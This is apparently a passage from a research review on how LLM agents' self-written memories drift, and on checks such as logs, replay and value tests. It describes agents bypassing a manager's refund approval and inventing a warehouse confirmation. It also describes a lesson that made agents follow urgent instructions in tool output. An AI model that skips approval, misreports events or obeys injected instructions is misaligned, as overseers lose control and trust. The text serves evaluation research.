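*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SSGM, a framework for agents that keep lasting notes. It pairs editable notes with a log that the agent can add to but never change. Before storing an update, the system checks whether it contradicts a set of protected facts. When the agent retrieves notes, a filter removes any that are out of date or that the user has no right to see. At regular intervals, the system corrects the notes by comparing them with the log.

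In their example of the error this should prevent, a user says they like mildly spicy food. Repeated rewriting turns this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent suggests wings made with one of the hottest chillies. The log would still contain the original remark, so comparing the memory with the log could restore it.

Lam and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the notes can drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, the total error after *T* rewrites is at most *Tε*. Correcting the notes after every *N* rewrites reduces the limit to about *Nε*, plus any error the correction leaves behind. Over 1,000 rewrites with a correction after every 20, the limit falls from 1,000*ε* to about 20*ε*, plus that remaining error.

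The proof assumes that the correction leaves only a small error that doesn't grow over time. An experiment would mainly have to show whether a language model can correct errors this well. A model that turned one refund into a general rule might read the log and make the same mistake again.

SSGM is a design, and its paper reports no experiments. The closest evidence comes from Liu's chains of agents, which learned more when they wrote each note from the full record instead of from the previous note. But Liu's agents went back to the record every time, while SSGM would do so only at intervals. Lam and colleagues also expect that checking every update would slow the agent down, and that a strict check might reject genuine changes, such as a user's new address.

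### Undoing a change afterwards

Deleting a bad note doesn't undo everything it caused. As Wang and colleagues point out, the agent may already have written other notes based on what it did while following the bad one. A full repair would have to trace those later notes and rewrite them from records that the bad note did not influence.

Monitoring can at least shorten the time a bad note stays in use. In the system that tests lessons before storage, the agent also checks whether each stored lesson has its expected effect and stops retrieving any that fails too often. Lessons failed in 3.1% of uses with this monitoring and 10.6% without it.

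*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tests a harder kind of repair. Some agents read a written description of their own character in every session and can edit it. The paper tests whether reversing an edit to this description restores the agent's earlier behaviour, even though the agent still has the notes it wrote in the meantime.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini began with a description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then had a series of conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which conversations to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

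A second model scored how decisive the agent's advice was on five difficult decisions, such as whether to release a software fix. The average score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was therefore

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

Tallam calls this evidence preliminary because it comes from one company's models and a handful of tasks. The memories also recorded that users wanted quick and confident answers, so the agent may have become more decisive by following those preferences, not because its description was edited. Testing this would require an agent to have the same conversations while keeping its original description throughout. If it became just as decisive, the edit would not have caused the change.

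A second experiment tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured how far their answers moved from the original in meaning and wording. After the restoration, GPT-4o mini's answers were on average 78% as far from the original in meaning as they had been with the edited description and memories, and 92% as far in wording. For Haiku, the figures were 80% and 95%.

Tallam warns that any change to a model's context can greatly change its answers, and that this experiment can't separate such an effect from a lasting influence of the edit. The memories consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers, and answer length affects the measure of wording. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration. Haiku's answers were further in meaning from the originals with the restored description and memories than with the edited description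 and no memories.

Another problem with the design is that Tallam wrote the 50 memories in advance, so they can't have carried forward any effect of editing the description. Tallam plans to add a condition that restores the description and clears the memories, but that would give the model exactly the same input as at the start. A better comparison would have agents write their own notes under the original and edited descriptions, then give both sets of notes to agents with the original description.

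### Which checks fit which distortions

The table shows what each check would probably catch. Most entries are inferences from how the checks work, but Tang and colleagues measured over-broad rules directly.

| Distortion | Testing on other tasks | Replaying the decision | Storing records only | Comparing with a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective keeping | No | No | Partly | Yes, if it looks for missing episodes |
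| Chance lessons | Usually | Only if the model judged the decision correctly | Partly | Only if it counts every outcome |
| Over-broad rules | Yes, if the tasks cover the right cases | No | Partly | Only if it checks the conditions |
| Invented events | Only if they lower the score | No | Partly | Yes |
| Loss through rewriting | Only if it retests every new version | No | Yes | Yes |

Testing or replaying a note can't reveal an episode that the agent never wrote about. However, testing a lesson on other tasks is a good defence against lessons learned from chance results. Suppose an unlucky failure leads an agent to prefer a tool that works 60% of the time to one that works 84% of the time. If the agent tries each tool once on each of eight tasks, the worse tool will succeed more often than the better one only about 8% of the time, and the lesson must still pass the other tests.

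Replaying the original decision can't show whether a rule is too broad, because it tests the rule only in the situation where it was right. Storing only records prevents an over-broad rule from lasting, but the agent can infer the same rule from the records again. Liang and colleagues found that some agents overgeneralise permissions even from a full transcript.

A log protects best against invented events if it separates what the agent wrote from what happened. If the furniture-shop agent claims that the warehouse confirmed a loss, its transcript will contain that claim, but a log of messages will show that nobody contacted the warehouse. A check against protected facts alone would miss the invented confirmation, because it doesn't contradict any of them. The same check would catch the rule about refunds up to £150 if the £100 approval limit was one of the protected facts.

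### Notes that pass because they work

These experiments mainly measure whether an agent completes its task, so a note that improves results but changes the agent's priorities could pass. Suppose the furniture-shop agent records that it can settle refunds faster by not asking the manager. If the tests check only that customers receive the right amount, this note will help with new refunds and not harm performance on old tasks. If the agent labels its original decision to skip approval as good, the note will also pass the replay test. The checks could even favour such notes, because asking permission takes time and sometimes leads to a refusal.

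In one partial exception, Tang and colleagues used a set of security tasks to also reject lessons that broke an important instruction or made the agent easier to manipulate. One lesson told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several of the tasks it was meant for but failed on five of the 16 designed to break it, and the system rejected it. The same method could protect other priorities if developers wrote tests for them. For many priorities, a language model would have to judge the results, and using one as the judge made the original tests less reliable.

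### A test that scores values

A test of values should use tasks that an agent can complete equally well whether or not it respects a limit. The furniture shop's refund rule would work. In the first episode, the agent writes its own note about the manager's exception for the £140 refund. In a new session, the agent has this note and deals with a different customer, who is owed £130. The manager is available and will approve the refund, so the customer gets the money whether or not the agent asks. The researchers would score only whether it asked, which they could check in the message log without a judge.

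Researchers should run each task with no memory, with the agent's note, and with a researcher's note of the same length and style that includes every condition of the exception. Since both notes are short and read like instructions, comparing the results they produce shows how much of the agent's note's effect comes from its content.

Some tasks should return to the original customer's refund, where the exception does apply, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by forgetting every permission it received. In other episodes, the manager should refuse an exception or thank the agent for asking.

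To use this as a check before storage, a developer could reject any note that makes the agent skip approval more often than the researcher's version does. This would take repeated runs, because a test with 30 sessions will miss a note that causes the agent to skip approval in one session out of ten about 4% of the time. The developer should also use new test cases for each round, so that notes can't pass by mentioning only the cases in the test. To see whether the agent's errors lean towards leniency or cancel out, the developer could average the results over equal numbers of permissive and restrictive episodes, including the rejected notes.
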